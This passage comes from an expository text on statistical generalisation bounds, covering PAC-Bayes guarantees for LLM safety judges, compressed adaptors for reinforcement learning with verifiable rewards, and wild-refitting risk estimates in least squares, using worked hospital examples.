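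*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) applies this idea to language models that judge whether another model's output is safe. One of the paper's adaptors for an eight-billion-parameter model has one two-bit number for each of 32 layers, 64 bits in all. A separate 16-bit scale for each layer brings the total to 576 bits, but sharing one scale across all the layers reduces it to 80.

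The table gives values of the bound for a classifier with a training error of 4 per cent and δ = 5 per cent. These values account for the few extra bits needed to mark where a description ends.

| Description of the adaptor | Upper bound, 1,000 cases | Upper bound, 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 80 bits | 15.7% | 6.8% |
| 576 bits | 43.7% | 12.3% |
| 100,000 bits | Over 99% | Over 99% |

By comparison, a classifier that makes 40 errors on 1,000 fresh patients has an upper bound of 5.2 per cent on its realised risk, however complex it is. A hospital that can obtain such a test set will usually get a better guarantee from it than from the training data alone.

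The bound covers all the models at once, so the hospital can choose among several after seeing the data. If it tries 20 configurations, recording which one it chose adds only five bits to the description. The training algorithm can also be any algorithm, including one that occasionally returns a terrible classifier. The bound for that classifier will be high if it does badly on the training data, and usually also if it has memorised the training outcomes, because its description will then be long. By contrast, no black-box test can reliably certify such an algorithm's average risk from one training set.

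### How tight the bounds are for large networks

Lamb and colleagues tested five safety judges on four benchmarks, measuring both error rate and the squared error of the predicted probabilities. The adaptor with the shared scale had the tightest bound in all 40 combinations. Adaptor size affected tightness more than the size of the underlying model. The guarantee applies only while the model being judged, its instructions and the mix of requests stay the same.

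*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) gives bounds for language models with billions of parameters that learn from automatically checked answers in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The guaranteed accuracy was within 6 to 11 per cent of the fine-tuned models' actual accuracy, and 9 to 51 per cent above that of the original models.

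Zhu and colleagues first trained a large adaptor without limiting its size, then trained a tiny one to imitate it. The bound's complexity penalty depends only on the final model, so the search for that model can be as elaborate as the analyst likes. The tiny adaptors were on average almost 15,000 times as compressible as the large ones, but kept only 84 to 97 per cent of their performance. A hospital using this method can train on all its records, but the guarantee covers only the compressed model, so the hospital may have to deploy a worse model than it could have had.

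Their bound uses a square-root margin like Hoeffding's. For an 80-bit adaptor and 10,000 tasks, the margin is at least 5.8 percentage points, whatever the accuracy. The kl bound in the table has a margin of only 2.8 points, because it is tighter when the training error is low, as it is here.

### Bounding and tracking

In least squares, no estimate that depends only on the residuals can follow the realised risk from one data set to the next. This also applies to wild refitting, where the refit adds to f̂ a least-squares fit of the sign-flipped residuals. The wild optimism therefore depends only on the residuals, the features and the random signs. With Gaussian noise and a correct linear model, the wild optimism is independent of the true optimism given the features.

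In the two samples of ten stays with identical cross-validation scores, the residuals are all ±0.9, but the average is exactly right in sample A and 0.6 days off in sample B. The true optimism is the squared error of the average, so it is 0 in A and 0.36 in B. If the random signs leave seven residuals positive and three negative, their average is 0.36, and the wild optimism at ρ = 4 is 4 × 0.36², or 0.52, in both samples. This is a correct upper bound for each sample, but it does not distinguish the hospital with the bad predictor from the other. If the signs cancel exactly, as they do about a quarter of the time here, the wild optimism is zero and only the remainder terms keep the bound valid.

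To be high enough for most data sets, a bound only has to reflect the usual size and spread of the optimism. In the example with 100 cases and 20 features, the optimism has mean 0.20 and standard deviation 0.06. The wild optimism with ρ = 2.7 exceeds the optimism in about 95 per cent of samples, even though the two are independent. As with confidence intervals for the realised risk, coverage is worse for bad models. The bound holds about 98 per cent of the time when the optimism equals its average, but only about 75 per cent of the time when it is two standard deviations higher.

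In Wainwright's experiments, wild estimates followed the true error across different curves, smoothing methods or tuning parameters, but the experiments did not compare repeated samples from one population. Changing the curve, method or parameter changes the usual size of the error, which can be seen in the residuals.

PAC-Bayes bounds can vary with the realised risk when the training error does, as it does for the false-alarm rates of Huang's classifiers. In least squares, the training error carries no information about the realised risk. A prior that favours coefficients near a chosen value makes the complexity term depend on the fitted coefficients, but as with shrinkage, this helps only if the chosen value is close to the true coefficients.

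If a hospital has a fixed limit on a model's realised risk, a valid bound below that limit can be enough, since the procedure will rarely give a bound lower than the realised risk. Such bounds may not help it choose the better of two models trained by the same algorithm on different samples of the same size. It would have to test both on fresh patients to find out which is better.
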